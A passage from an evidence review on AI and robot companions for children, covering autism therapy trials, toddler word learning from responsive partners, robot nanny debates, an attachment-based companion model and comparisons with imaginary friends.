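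Newer trials have control groups, although they test robots as therapists more than as companions. *Effectiveness of robotic intervention on improving social development and participation* (Chung, Sin and Chow, 2025) compared robot-delivered sessions with similar sessions led by a human therapist and with a control group. The robot group improved most in communication and social give-and-take, according to Hedrih's *Robot-assisted therapy improves communication in autistic children* (2025). Daniel David and colleagues gave children averaging four years old 12 sessions of robot-assisted therapy in a clinic. The results in this trial of 69 children matched those of conventional treatment, according to HealthDay's *Robot assisted therapy beneficial for children with autism* (2026).

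*Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes the findings of six studies on joint attention as mixed. The review *Parental involvement in robot-mediated intervention* includes a study in which children paid more attention to the other people in the room, especially their parents, as treatment went on. Robots can evidently help some autistic children practice social skills, but a dozen sessions in a clinic are too few to test whether a companion should stay the same friend as a child grows.

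### What happened when families put the robot away

*Engagement Is Not Transfer* (Meng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing the two views against each other. The researchers recruited 40 autistic children aged 5 to 9 who had been using Qrobot, a talking desktop penguin sold in China, for no more than three months. Half the families, chosen at random, kept using it for another eight weeks, while the other half stored it out of sight.

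| Average score | Kept the robot: start, then week 8 | Put it away: start, then week 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Social motivation, rated by a parent or guardian | 35.1, then 30.2 | 32.8, then 41.2 |
| Empathy, rated by a parent or guardian | 37.4, then 34.9 | 34.8, then 40.6 |
| Reading emotions from pictures of eyes (out of 28) | 13.8, then 13.3 | 13.8, then 16.6 |
| Anxiety, rated by a parent or guardian (lower is better) | 37.8, then 32.6 | 40.4, then 40.2 |

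Both views have some support here. The children who kept the robot became less anxious. One mother said her son used to scream for more than half an hour when upset and now calmed down in about twenty minutes. But another child in this group retreated to a corner with the robot when guests came. A third could name the emotions in the robot's pictures but seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried. In a family that had put the robot away, a boy began in the third week to bring his parents picture books and ask them to read. He also started watching other children at the playground and sometimes tried to join them.

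The children who kept Qrobot rated it 98 out of 100 for ease of use. A company that judged Qrobot only by how much children liked it would have considered it a complete success.

Parents knew whether they had put the robot away, and those who had may have looked harder for improvement. That cannot explain the results of the emotion test, which the children took themselves. But 11 of the 18 families who completed the study without the robot described doing more together, such as reading or playing outdoors, and this extra attention might have produced the gains. Nine described more time with tablets or television. The children in this group also had a history of autism that was about six months longer on average, although the differences between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

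A second report of the trial, *Beyond Usability* (Meng, Long and colleagues, 2026), gives different numbers for the children without the robot. It lists 21 children in that group instead of 18, and a final social motivation score of 37.2 instead of 41.2. Both reports show the same direction of change, but the size of the effect on social motivation is uncertain.

The trial also compared keeping a robot with removing it all at once, so it did not test fading the robot out gradually, which Meng and colleagues recommend as a next step. They also suggest activities that need a parent or sibling, and a task at the end of each session, such as asking someone how they feel today. For anxiety, they would have the robot start a breathing exercise and a parent take over after a short time. That might preserve some of the relief while bringing the child back into contact with a person.

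### Feeling rejected, or staying too young

A child may experience a companion's withdrawal as rejection. When the company behind the robot Moxie announced in 2024 that it would close, one parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated, as Longreads (2026) reports. A planned withdrawal might hurt differently, because the child could think the friend had chosen to leave.

The children in the Qrobot trial took the robot's removal fairly well. One asked a few times where it had gone and adapted after about a week, and interviews with parents revealed no lasting distress. But these children had known the robot for three months at most, and a child who had talked with one companion since toddlerhood would have much more to lose. The researchers had also told the parents what to expect and how to respond, and the families could have the robot back after the trial.

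A parting gift may help a child after a companion's short stay. In *ELLA* (2026), researchers lent a storytelling robot to ten children for eight days, then gave each child a photo of the child with the robot and a small 3D-printed copy of it.

Attachment theory suggests instead that a companion could act like a secure base, remaining available without pushing the child away. It would stop starting conversations but continue to answer, so that the child is the one who leaves. This is close to what Smit calls "leading by following". This approach works less well for a child who has nobody else to go to, and the companion would then have to do more to bring in a parent, a teacher or a club.

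The opposite danger is that a companion that never changes may hold back a child's development. One that has soothed a child since preschool might still be soothing them at eleven, when they need help thinking through a problem or the courage to tell a friend about it.

Children sometimes outgrow a robot without losing their affection for it. In 2025 Zhao and McEwen interviewed 19 families who had hosted a reading robot four years earlier, when their children were 3 to 6. The children no longer needed its lessons, but 18 of the families still had it. Many still charged it or turned it on, some used it to play music, and some treated it as a keepsake. The robot had stayed the same while its role in the family changed. However, a robot with fixed preschool lessons is easy to outgrow, whereas a modern conversational companion can always find something new to talk about, so a child may never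 have the same reason to move on.

A companion can also keep the same character while changing its behavior, as a good grandparent does. Gupta and Hsu (2026), in *Embedded AI Companion System on Edge Devices*, designed software for a toy that learns the child's name, age and gender when they first talk. It uses these details in every later reply, along with a personality profile that it updates after each conversation. A toy like this could speak differently to the same child at five and at nine. It could also make the problem worse, because an age recorded once goes out of date, and a profile that described a five-year-old as timid could still affect how the toy treated the child years later.

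These replies bring the two views much closer, since a companion could keep the same character and warmth while prompting less and expecting more. The views still differ over a child who is content to have no other friend. A companion that steps back would try to change that, while one that stays the same would mainly try to remain reliable.

### "You're my best friend"

A child of any age might say this to a long-lived companion. The replies below illustrate how each kind of companion could answer honestly.

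| Age | A companion that steps back | A companion that stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "Thank you! I'm a talking toy. Let's show your mom the game we made up." | "Thank you! I'm your talking toy, and we can play again tomorrow." |
| 9 | "Thank you. I'm a computer program, so I can't come to your birthday party. Who would you like to invite?" | "Thank you. I'm a computer program, but I still have the dragon story we started when you were five. Shall we add to it?" |
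| 13 | "I'm a program, so I can't sit with you at lunch. Is there someone at school you could tell some of this to? I can help you plan how to start." | "You can talk to me just as you always have. I'm a program, so you don't have to worry about what I think of you." |
| 16 | "A friend can need your help too, and a program can't. Is there anyone you have that with?" | "We've been talking since you were small. I'm still a program, and you can come back whenever you like, even after months away." |

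For a five-year-old, the evidence slightly favors showing the game to a parent. Scassellati and colleagues saw gains with a robot that brought a caregiver into the play, and some children who kept Qrobot played with it instead of turning to people. For a nine-year-old, the question about the party would help a child who has classmates to invite but could hurt one who doesn't. With a child who has no one to invite, the companion might begin with the dragon and then suggest reading the story to someone.

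None of these home trials included anyone over 12, so the choice for teenagers has to be based on argument rather than trial results. The constant companion's reply at 13 is comforting, but its ease could make classmates seem harder for a lonely teenager to face. The reply about coming back at 16 suits a teenager with other friends because it leaves them free to go. A teenager without other friends also needs to be asked the question about people.

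For children aged about 5 to 12, the evidence supports a companion that keeps a familiar character, limits its sessions, and regularly directs the child to a parent or playmate. If it calms an anxious autistic child, the family has reason to keep it while a parent learns to lead the calming routine. With a teenager, the companion can stay recognizable and kind, but it should start fewer conversations. If the teenager has no one else, it should also help with the first message to a classmate.

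## Toddlers: whether a machine can share in a caregiver's role

A five-year-old who meets a talking robot already has people to turn to for comfort, a language, and some practice at conversation. A one-year-old is still acquiring all three, mostly through exchanges in which an adult responds to a look, a noise or a pointed finger. Machines can now respond too, and a good enough one could take on part of a caregiver's job if the responses help a child develop no matter who gives them. If it does matter who responds, faster and cleverer replies won't help.

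A caregiver's role includes teaching the child to talk and becoming someone the child trusts for comfort. The review *From behavioral synchrony to language and beyond* notes that psychologists have often studied these separately. A machine might be able to do one without the other.

### What would count as attachment to a machine

Ainsworth studied attachment with a procedure called the Strange Situation. A parent and a child of about one enter an unfamiliar room with toys, a stranger joins them, and the parent twice leaves and comes back. The child may show four signs of attachment: staying near the parent, going to the parent for comfort when upset, exploring more freely while the parent is there, and protesting when the parent leaves. Observers pay most attention to the reunions. The child must also direct these signs at a particular person, because a child who takes comfort equally from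 anyone may simply need comfort.

A toddler could easily show the first sign with a machine. Toddlers follow dogs around and drag blankets from room to room, so carrying a talking toy everywhere doesn't show much. A better test would be which way the child runs after a loud bang when the toy and a parent are on opposite sides of the room.

A talking machine cannot pick up a frightened toddler, so it has little to offer as a safe haven. Some toddlers find the machine itself frightening. *Social robots in research on social and cognitive development* (Flatebø, Tran and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 29 studies of robots with children under three, and three of those studies reported fear of the robot as a difficulty.

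A researcher could test whether a machine serves as a secure base by seeing whether a toddler explores a strange room more boldly with it there than without it. Protest at separation is weak evidence by itself, since many toddlers scream when a parent takes away a tablet. A better sign would be a child who stayed upset until that particular machine came back. None of the studies that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed was about attachment. They were mostly about whether toddlers think a robot is alive, understand its actions, imitate it or can converse with it.

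### Learning words from someone who answers

The evidence about word learning is much better. In a 2014 study, Sarah Roseberry, Kathy Hirsh-Pasek and Roberta Golinkoff taught 36 two-year-olds made-up verbs, such as "meeping" for a way of turning a toy. They randomly assigned each child to learn from a person in the room, a person on live video chat, or a recording of the person teaching another child. *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens* describes the test, in which each child saw two film clips side by side and was asked to find the meeping. Children who had learned in the room or by video chat looked longer at the right clip, while those who had watched the recording did not appear to have learned the verbs. According to SRCD's *Responsive Interactions Key to Toddlers’ Ability to Learn Language* (2013), the children who had learned the verbs could also apply them to the same actions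 performed by different people.

The recording offered similar words and actions, but the speaker could not respond to the child watching, so responsiveness is the likely reason for the difference. However, every responsive partner in the experiment was human, so it did not test whether a responsive machine would have the same effect.

Georgene Troseth and colleagues had found something similar with a hidden toy. Two-year-olds who watched on video as an experimenter hid the toy found it 27% of the time, compared with 77% for those who were in the room. In a second experiment, the person on screen first played with the children for five minutes over a live link. These children found the toy 65% of the time, compared with 35% for children who saw a recording.

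A later experiment was less encouraging. In *Let's Chat*, Troseth, Strouse and colleagues (2018) taught 176 toddlers the word "modi" for an odd household object. The speaker named the object while looking at it in a bucket that hid it from the child. A second object was visible in a clear container, so the child had to work out what the speaker was looking at. Each child had four chances to pick the modi, so guessing would give an average score of 2.

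| How the speaker taught the word | Score at 24 months | Score at 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| In the room, responding to the child | 2.64* | 3.09* |
| In the room, following a script | 1.95 | 2.95* |
| On live video, responding to the child | 2.23 | 2.55 |
| On recorded video | 2.18 | 2.00 |

*Reliably better than guessing.

In this task, the 30-month-olds learned from an unresponsive person in the room, so responsiveness was not necessary at that age. It was also not enough, since neither age group learned reliably from a responsive person on a screen. With only 22 children in each cell of the table, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from live video. At 24 months, the differences between the four methods were not statistically reliable.

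The task was also harder than Roseberry's. Children heard the new word four times instead of twelve, and they had to connect an object on a screen with a real one in front of them. They had no warm-up game with the person on screen and no earlier experience of video chat. Troseth and colleagues cite other experiments in which toddlers learned more from video chat when an adult sat beside them and responded to the person on screen. Chalkbeat's *Study* (2019) gives the example of a parent who helps during a call with a grandmother by asking, "What's she holding?" If a two-year-old needs that help with a real grandmother, they will probably need it with an AI character on a screen too.

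Some of the teaching does not need a responsive person. In an experiment with tablets, children aged 24 to 30 months learned a new word from a recorded actress only if they had to touch the exact box where each object was hidden. Touching anywhere on the screen to continue the video didn't help. A machine can respond this precisely, and a robot or toy can do so without a screen. In one of the studies that Flatebø and colleagues reviewed, two-year-olds kept to a topic longer when a toy robot's replies built on what they had said. In other studies they reviewed, toddlers imitated robots but imitated people more often.

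The newest robot experiment, *Effects of praise from a social robot on task persistence* (Ishibashi, Shinya and colleagues, 2026), gave 58 children aged 18 to 24 months a stacking toy that they could not complete. Each child had two rounds of two minutes each, in random order, one with praise for their effort every ten seconds and one without. The praise came from a small robot for some children and from a person for others. With the robot, children spent an average of 32 seconds trying when praised and 26 seconds when not. With the person, they spent 25 and 21 seconds. Praise from the robot and from the person seemed to help about equally, although the effect was small and only just statistically significant.

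This is weak evidence that a robot can act as a caregiver. The praise came on a timer, whatever the child was doing, and a human operator turned the robot's head and body to follow the child. The child's mother was also in the room, so if the child had a secure base, it was probably her.

Çeri and Yılmaz (2026), in *Artificial intelligence interaction is not equivalent to social interaction*, acknowledge that they base much of what they say about AI and children under five on analogy with older children. Research has shown that toddlers notice and use contingent responses, but not that months of conversation with a modern chatbot would teach them to talk.

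### A robot in the nursery for five months

Tanaka, Cicourel and Movellan (2007), in *Socialization between toddlers and robots at an early childhood education center*, observed toddlers with a robot for much longer. In 2005 they brought QRIO, a 23-inch walking humanoid, into a university nursery in San Diego for 45 sessions over five months. The class had about a dozen children, none older than two. The children could leave the robot's room whenever they liked, and a teacher was present whenever a child was in it.

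Undergraduates who did not know the purpose of the study watched videos of 15 sessions, chosen at random, and turned a dial to rate how well the children and the robot were interacting. During the first ten sessions QRIO seemed unresponsive because children had gone by the time it waved at them. From the eleventh session it giggled as soon as anyone touched its head. This simple response started many exchanges, and the ratings rose steadily over the first 27 sessions.

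The researchers then made the robot predictable for 15 sessions. In the first six, it danced to the same song 20 times in a row, with ten seconds of silence in between. The ratings fell within minutes and kept falling from session to session. An expensively choreographed dance did no better than one the robot improvised from movement it detected around it. When the researchers restored QRIO's full range of behavior for the last three sessions, the ratings recovered.

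At first the children touched QRIO quite differently from the way they touched each other, but by the end they mostly touched its hands and arms, as they did with other children. They were rough with a lifeless toy robot but never with QRIO. Tanaka and colleagues concluded that the toddlers had bonded with QRIO and come to treat it more as a peer than as a toy.

A peer is not an attachment figure, and much of the care in this classroom went from the children to the robot. When its battery ran low and it lay down, they covered it with a blanket and said "night-night". Early in the study some cried when it fell over, and after a month they helped it up. The researchers did not measure whether a child who was hurt or frightened went to QRIO for comfort.

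QRIO also had a human operator, who sent it an instruction about every two minutes, such as which way to walk or when to dance. Tanaka and colleagues thought this did little except vary the robot's behavior when it was idle, turn it toward the middle of the room and keep it from bumping into things. But variety was one of the things the children lost when QRIO became predictable, so the operator may have mattered more than the team thought. The same team soon tried a cheaper robot without an operator in a two-week study, and reported that it improved toddlers' vocabulary (Movellan, Eckhardt and colleagues, 2009, *Sociable robot improves toddler vocabulary skills*).

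A companion built in 2026 could produce endless variety by itself, so QRIO's limitations mostly no longer apply. The children's loss of interest is still informative, although boredom may not have been the only cause, since the dancing robot also gave them less to do with it. Predictability makes a game dull, but it comforts a toddler who wakes at night and wants the same person to do the same thing as last time. A company that tuned a companion to hold a toddler's attention would reward novelty, and might take that attention as a sign of attachment.

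### The argument over robot nannies

Noel and Amanda Sharkey, researchers in robotics and AI, gave the best-known warning about such machines in *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010). They were concerned about robots replacing a child's main caregivers for part or all of the day. Their main fear, based on research into attachment disorders, was emotional harm, but they also discussed privacy, physical restraint, the deception of children and accountability.

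The journal published replies alongside the article. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson titled hers "Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage", and the roboticists Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse argued that it was too early to worry. The Sharkeys answered that robot nannies already had "a wheel in the door".

The objection that it was too early is much weaker now that machines can hold a conversation. Bryson's more optimistic view could still be right for ordinary use, since children can attach to more than one caregiver. Research on children who had almost no reliable care is also weak evidence about a toddler who plays with a robot for half an hour while a parent cooks. But the Sharkeys' case gets stronger the more time the machine spends replacing a person.

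Harry Harlow's experiments with baby monkeys, which Tanaka and colleagues cite to show the importance of touch, are also relevant to this dispute. Frightened monkeys clung to a cloth-covered dummy and then explored from it, much as a child does with a parent. Yet monkeys raised with dummies and without other monkeys grew up unable to behave normally with their own kind. An infant can therefore show signs of attachment to an object that does little of what a caregiver does, so a toddler's obvious love for a robot would not show that the robot was good for the child. The monkeys were severely deprived, however, so the experiments do not predict harm from a toy in a loving home.

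### A companion designed around attachment theory

In *DINOCOMPANION*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to build attachment theory into a machine companion shaped like a small dinosaur, with a camera, a speaker and a touch sensor. They trained its language model on recordings of 128 caregivers with children aged 2 to 10, for which annotators had rated possible replies from 1 to 7 for preference and from 0 to 4 for risk.

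In training, a reply's value is its preference score minus a weight times its risk score. The weight starts at 0.45 and increases when the model is uncertain. Suppose a playful reply scores 6 for preference and 2 for risk, while a plainer one scores 5 and 0. At the starting weight, the playful reply wins, 5.1 to 5. If uncertainty doubles the weight, the playful reply drops to 4.2 and the plainer one wins. This is a sensible rule for a machine that has to interpret a two-year-old's speech and moods.

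The team also wrote a test of ten skills, including recognizing emotions, comforting a child, encouraging exploration and remembering earlier conversations. Child development specialists supplied the correct answers for more than 47,000 short clips. The dinosaur's model averaged 57%, ahead of two general-purpose models of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro at 53% and GPT-4o at 51%. Human experts averaged 72% on a sample of the tasks.

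Wang and colleagues call the model's secure-base skills exceptional, but in their results Gemini scored higher on them, by 75% to 73%. The dinosaur's model scored 70% on spotting signs of insecure attachment, while the general model they had built it from scored 78%. When they removed the penalty for risk from the training, the average score rose to 60% but the model's ability to detect risk collapsed, so a developer who aimed only for the highest average would have chosen the less safe version.

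Even a perfect score would show only that the model's ratings of the clips matched the specialists'. The researchers don't report whether children who lived with the dinosaur became more secure, talked more or were easier to comfort. To find out, someone would have to give the companion to randomly chosen families, wait several months, and observe the children with their parents as well as with the machine.

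The design's aims also conflict. According to one of the paper's diagrams, the toy should attract users with "strong stickiness", meaning that they keep coming back, whereas a secure base works when the child leaves it to play elsewhere.

### When a device quiets the parents

A talking machine could affect a toddler even if the child mostly ignored it, by changing how much the adults talk. In *Screen Time and Parent-Child Talk* (Brushe, Haag and colleagues, 2024), children in 220 Australian families wore a small recorder for 16 hours every six months from 12 to 36 months of age. At 36 months, each extra minute of screen time was associated with 6.6 fewer words from adults and 1.1 fewer conversational turns, in which the child or the adult answers the other. The researchers estimated that a child with the average 172 minutes of screen time could be missing 194 turns a day, compared with the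 734 that the average child had.

The estimate depends heavily on statistical adjustment. In the raw figures for that age, children with more screen time had no fewer turns. The gap appeared only after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the mother's education and how often the family sang or played together. The study was also about screens in general, not AI.

Losing conversation probably has a modest effect on a child's language. Brushe, Mittinty and colleagues (2025), in *The Causal Effect of Parent–Child Interactions on Child Language Development*, used data from the same project to estimate the effect of conversational turns between six months and age four. They estimated that moving all children from a fairly quiet home, at the 25th percentile, to a typical one would add about 185 turns a day on average and raise language scores at age four by about two points, on a test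 where roughly two-thirds of children score between 85 and 115. A device that ran for most of the day could cause a larger loss.

In one experiment described in *Young Children Learning from Touch Screens*, parents who read an electronic book with buttons and sounds to children of three or five said less about the story than parents who read ordinary books, and spent more time telling the child to stop pressing things. In a second experiment, three-year-olds understood more of the story from a paper book than from an electronic one. The review suggests that software could behave differently when an adult joins in and let the adult do the talking, an approach that would suit an AI companion.

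### From 1 to 3, a companion for the parent

Delaney and Chen, in *Developmental Considerations and Practical Recommendations for Parents and Early Childhood Educators*, advise against smart speakers and other disembodied AI for children under three. One of their reasons is that such devices, like television, talk too fast for toddlers. A developer could fix that by slowing the voice down.

Their other example would be harder to fix. A two-year-old called Oakleigh learned from her cousins that "play the last song" made a speaker play "The Wheels on the Bus". When she tried it herself a few days later, the speaker played her uncle's punk rock at full volume, and she ran out of the room in tears. The speaker had promptly done exactly what she said, but it took a person to see what she had meant and comfort her.

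For ages 1 to 3, the evidence supports a companion that addresses the parent rather than trying to befriend the child. When a parent mentions that a one-year-old has started pointing, the companion could suggest naming whatever the child points at, then waiting for a reply. Before a two-year-old's video call with a grandparent, it could suggest a question for the parent to ask during the call. It might offer the words of a song for the parent to sing. If the child spoke to it, it would answer briefly, with something like "Let's ask Daddy". If the child cried, it would alert an adult and leave the comforting to them.

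Some evidence suggests that human coaches can help parents talk with their toddlers. Brushe and colleagues cite an American home-visiting program, tested with 149 low-income mothers and their toddlers, that increased how much and how well the mothers talked to their children. The improvement was still present when the children were 38 months old, though the researchers did not measure the children's own language then. Whether an AI coach could do the same is untested.

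If parents want a toddler to use an AI toy anyway, Çeri and Yılmaz suggest keeping the use short, giving it a definite purpose and having a caregiver direct it. Those conditions come mostly from research on older children, but they would limit how much conversation the toddler loses and the chance of the child being frightened with nobody there. A companion for parents should save most of its advice until the child is asleep, because earlier research that Brushe, Haag and colleagues cite links parents' phone use with less attention to their small children.

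## What imaginary friends do for children, and whether an AI companion does the same

Children as young as two or three hold conversations with their stuffed animals. Many go on to invent a friend who stays for months or years, and most psychologists who study such friends now think they are healthy. The software company Aura called AI "the new imaginary friend" in a 2025 report, according to Axios' *AI companions*. Aura probably didn't mean this as praise, since it also reported that just over a third of children's companionship chats with AI involved violence. But a toy company could use the phrase to reassure parents, by arguing that imaginary friends are good for children and that one that really talks should be even better. That argument holds only if imaginary friends cause the good outcomes associated with them, and if an AI companion shares the features that produce those outcomes.

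### Who counts as an imaginary friend

Most researchers start from Margaret Svendsen's 1934 definition of an imaginary companion, quoted in *A Developmental Investigation of Children's Imaginary Companions* (Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson, 1993). She defined it as an invisible character that a child names and talks about, or plays with directly, for at least several months, and that has "an air of reality for the child but no apparent objective basis". Later researchers included dolls and toys to which the child gives a personality, arguing that these do similar things for a child's thinking (Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues, 2026, *A cross-national study examining imaginary companions and face pareidolia*). An AI companion doesn't meet Svendsen's definition, because a voice from a speaker has an obvious objective basis. An AI toy could meet the broader definition if the child made up its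 personality, but such toys usually come with a personality already built in.

Estimates of how many children have an imaginary friend range from under a fifth to about two-thirds. Much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Taylor and Mottweiler (2008), in *Imaginary Companions*, put the share at about 65% of children up to the age of seven if toys count, and 37% if they don't. Both figures include companions the child has since given up. When asked whether they currently had one, 28% of preschoolers and 31% of school-age children said yes, according to Fox News' *Imaginary friends common among older children*.

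Estimates of how many children have imaginary friends also depend on who is asked, and in which country. In the 1993 study, three of the 12 parents whose children had a companion did not know it existed. Older children may forget. Of the 850 adolescents in *Childhood imaginary companionship and mental health in adolescence*, only 17.6% remembered having had an invisible companion. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues cite an analysis in which children in the United States, Europe and Oceania reported invisible friends up to ten times as often as children in Japan. When two-thirds of children are said to have an imaginary friend, about half of those friends are toys, such as stuffed animals, that the child treats as having a personality.

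### What goes with having one

Marjorie Taylor, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, did much of the work that changed the stereotype of a child with an imaginary friend as shy, troubled and in need of real friends. *The characteristics and correlates of fantasy in school-age children* (Taylor, Carlson and colleagues, 2004) reports a follow-up of 100 of 152 children first tested as preschoolers three years earlier. As preschoolers, those who had an imaginary companion or pretended to be a character had tended to do better on tests of theory of mind, the understanding that other people have their own thoughts and beliefs.

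Three years later, the children played with imaginary companions as much as before, but the benefits were less clear. Children who did not pretend to be someone else scored lower on understanding emotions, but those with an imaginary companion had no advantage on that test, as Severson and Woodard (2018) point out in *Imagining Others' Minds*. If pretending does teach children about feelings, playing a character may teach them more than having an imaginary companion. That would be a reason to avoid an AI companion that plays all the characters itself.

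Davis, Meins and Fernyhough (2014), in *Children with Imaginary Companions Focus on Mental Characteristics*, asked 159 five-year-olds to talk about a real-life best friend. Of these children, 68 (43%) also described an imaginary companion. A researcher who did not know which children had companions classified the remarks, counting "He's kind when I hurt myself" as a remark about the friend's mind, but not "She rides a bicycle". On average, 30% of the remarks by children with a companion were about the friend's mind, compared with 13% for the other children.

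The researchers also looked for several other differences and did not find them. On six theory-of-mind tasks, the children with companions averaged 4.2 out of 6 and the others 4.0, a gap that could easily be chance. Mothers and teachers did not rate the children with companions as kinder, better behaved or less anxious. So a child with an imaginary friend may think about other people's minds more often without understanding them any better. Only half of the mothers knew of the companion their child described, but the results were the same when the researchers counted only companions that a mother had confirmed.

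Davis, Slater and colleagues (2022), in *Autistic children who create imaginary companions*, surveyed 124 parents of autistic children aged 5 to 12. Although autistic children tend to pretend less than other children, 49% of the parents said their child had created an imaginary companion, compared with 16% in an earlier study. Parents who reported a companion rated their children higher than the other parents did on understanding minds (66 against 56, on a scale from 21 to 84) and on social skills (88 against 72, on a scale from 35 to 140). Their children were also more interested in making friends, but did not have significantly more close friends.

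In that survey, the same parent reported whether the child had an imaginary friend and rated the child. A parent who watches a child's play closely might notice both an imaginary friend and small signs of social understanding that another parent would miss. Based on the published statistics, the comparisons that adjusted for language ability also seem to include fewer than 40 of the 124 children.

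Children treat invisible friends differently from toys they give a personality. When the psychologist Tracy Gleason and colleagues interviewed the mothers of 78 children, the mothers mostly described friendly relationships with invisible companions, whereas children usually looked after their toys. Children often gave a toy a personality simply because they had been given the toy, while mothers often thought an invisible friend met a need for a relationship. Gleason also asked 60 four-year-olds about their relationships. They looked to parents for help, associated siblings with conflict, and described real and imaginary friends similarly.

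An AI toy falls between the two kinds. It is a physical object like a doll, but it can hold a conversation and usually knows more than the child does. In *Imaginary Companions and Young Children's Coping and Competence*, a study of 72 children aged 3 to 6, neither having a companion nor the type of companion made a difference to how the children coped with problems. But children who treated their companion as an equal chose more constructive ways of coping, and their teachers rated them as more socially competent. A four-year-old may find it hard to be the equal of a toy that can answer any question, though the study does not show that equality caused these differences.

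By the age of 12 or so, an invisible friend is unusual, and adults approve of it less. Taylor, Hulette and Dishion (2010), in *Longitudinal outcomes of young high-risk adolescents*, interviewed 152 middle school children at high risk of developing behavior problems. Only 13 had an invisible friend at the time. Classmates tended not to prefer their company, and their parents saw more problem behavior in them, but the 13 reported more positive ways of coping. By the end of high school, they scored better than the others on a combined measure of adjustment. The result is encouraging, but 13 teenagers are too few to support strong conclusions.

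Some teenagers make a friend of a diary, as Anne Frank did by writing to an invented "Kitty". *The Validation of the Free Fantasy Questionnaire for Children and Adolescents* (Donfrancesco, Vezzani and colleagues, 2019) summarizes research on such companions by the German psychologist Inge Seiffge-Krenke, which found that adolescents with an imaginary companion had as many friends as others their age and were just as close to them. Seiffge-Krenke also reports, in *Close friendship and imaginary companions in adolescence* (1993), that teenagers prefer a close friend of their own sex to an imaginary one. A diary can't easily take the place of a friend because it never replies, so a teenager who wants a reply has to turn to a person or, now, a chatbot.

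### Which came first

None of these studies gave imaginary friends to some children and not to others, so they cannot show that the friend caused the benefit. Davis, Meins and Fernyhough acknowledge that children who already think a lot about their friends' feelings may be more likely to invent a companion. They lean toward the view that having a companion leads children to think more about their friends' feelings, because the companions that mothers knew about had existed for 25 months on average and were probably older than the children's school friendships.

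But an interest in minds could come before either. Moriguchi, Kanakogi and colleagues (2016), in *Goal Attribution toward Non-Human Objects during Infancy Predicts Imaginary Companion Status*, tested babies before their first birthday and followed up at age four. Babies' tendency to treat a non-human object as having a goal predicted whether they would later have an imaginary companion. On this evidence, an imaginary friend may be partly a product of a child's social imagination, which a company would not provide by supplying a ready-made friend.

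Some correlations link imaginary companions to worse outcomes, and they need the same caution. The adolescents who remembered a companion reported more distress than the others. In Davis, Webster and colleagues (2019), *Adult report of childhood imaginary companions and adversity*, adults who remembered one reported more hallucination-like symptoms, but childhood adversity helped explain the link. Hardship may both lead a child to invent a friend and cause the problems later associated with having had one.

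### Friends who misbehave

The children who talked to Taylor and Mottweiler often described imaginary friends who were less agreeable than adults tend to assume. These friends came and went as they pleased, bossed the children about, talked too loudly and would not share. "She hits me on the head and puts yogurt in my hair," one child complained.

One explanation for imaginary friends is that they let children practice dealing with conflict safely (University of Washington, *Imaginary friends*, 2004). For *The role of imaginary companion in the life of only children* (2023), Yazdi Panah, Zareei Mahmoodabadi and Dehghani interviewed 34 only children aged 6 to 9 in Mashhad, Iran. When one seven-year-old's father raised his voice at her, her imaginary friend told her to rebel and say all the bad things she wanted to say. She refused because it would hurt her father's feelings.

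This kind of practice has limits. *The psychological significance of play with imaginary companions in early childhood* notes that an imaginary friend does not give the immediate feedback that a real playmate does. Difficulty alone also doesn't make an imaginary friend good for a child. One girl in Mashhad said that some of her imaginary friends scared her at night with snakes and spiders. *The bully in my mind*, a thesis based on interviews with 107 children aged 3 to 8, concludes that, with both real and imaginary friends, having a positive relationship mattered most for social and emotional development.

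Even so, these friends complicate Suskind and Grindal's argument from friction, because many children invent someone much less obliging than the talking toys on sale.

### How children let them go

Taylor, Cartwright and Carlson asked four-year-olds to invite their imaginary companions to the laboratory on a toy telephone. In one child's pretend play, the companion took eight minutes to arrive because she had to come from across town. About seven months later, the researchers saw 12 children with imaginary companions again, and seven still played with the same one. Of 14 children without an imaginary companion, nine still played with the real friend they had described the first time, a similar proportion.

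These friendships ended in different ways. One child seemed to have forgotten the friend altogether. Another said that Tompy had been a good friend but was "defective" and had died. This child would talk only about Tompy's replacement, a small mouse called Gadget. Children who lost interest in one companion had usually moved on to another friend, real or imaginary.

According to figures that Severson and Woodard cite, about a third of nine-year-olds have an invisible friend, but only 9% of twelve-year-olds do. A few people still have a companion as adults. Davis, Fernyhough and colleagues surveyed 291 British and Chinese adults, and about 11% had one at the time, usually a toy. People with such a friend may have been more likely to answer a survey about imagination, though. The companions in the study of five-year-olds had lasted at most four years when the mothers reported them. An AI companion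 that stayed from toddlerhood to seventeen would last longer than nearly all of these companions.

### Where the two differ

A child makes up everything about an imaginary friend. "I can pretend he's whatever I want him to be," one child told Taylor's team. A boy in Mashhad said of his imaginary friends, "I control them, and I write their story." A child makes up at most half of an AI companion's character, because the company chooses its voice and manners and the software composes every reply. The child can still pretend with it, as children do with each other, but it may not play along. One talking toy refused an imaginary present. A companion may also play along too eagerly, adding new characters before the child has finished with the first.

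Children nearly always know that an imaginary friend is pretend. In a study of 86 children with invisible friends, Taylor and Mottweiler found that 83 showed no sign of confusion, two were a little unclear and one seemed to think the friend was real. In about 40% of their interviews, children volunteered that the friend was made up. Researchers have to be careful how they ask, though. In the 1993 study, most of the children without companions, who were pretending that an absent real friend was in the room, also said that somebody could see or touch the friend. They were joining in the game, and a child who tells a researcher that a robot is alive may be doing the same.

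Unlike an imaginary friend, an AI companion really does answer, and it may remember what the child said yesterday. The child has to work out which parts of the friendship are real, and the children who most enjoy invisible friends may find this hardest. Severson and Woodard studied 90 children aged 5, 7 and 9, and found that those who often played with an invisible friend more readily attributed feelings and thoughts to technology and inanimate nature than the others did. Severson and Woodard note that children sometimes mean these attributions seriously, even though they know the object is not biologically alive.

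A child can usually dismiss an imaginary friend at will. One nine-year-old boy in Mashhad locked his imaginary friends in a toy basket when they bothered him. This control is not complete, and a girl of the same age worried that her friend might never come back. But nobody else could take her friend away. A company can withdraw an AI companion from every child at once, as Character.AI did when it removed open-ended chat for users under 18. A child may also find an AI companion harder to dismiss, since some companion apps send messages that nobody asked for.

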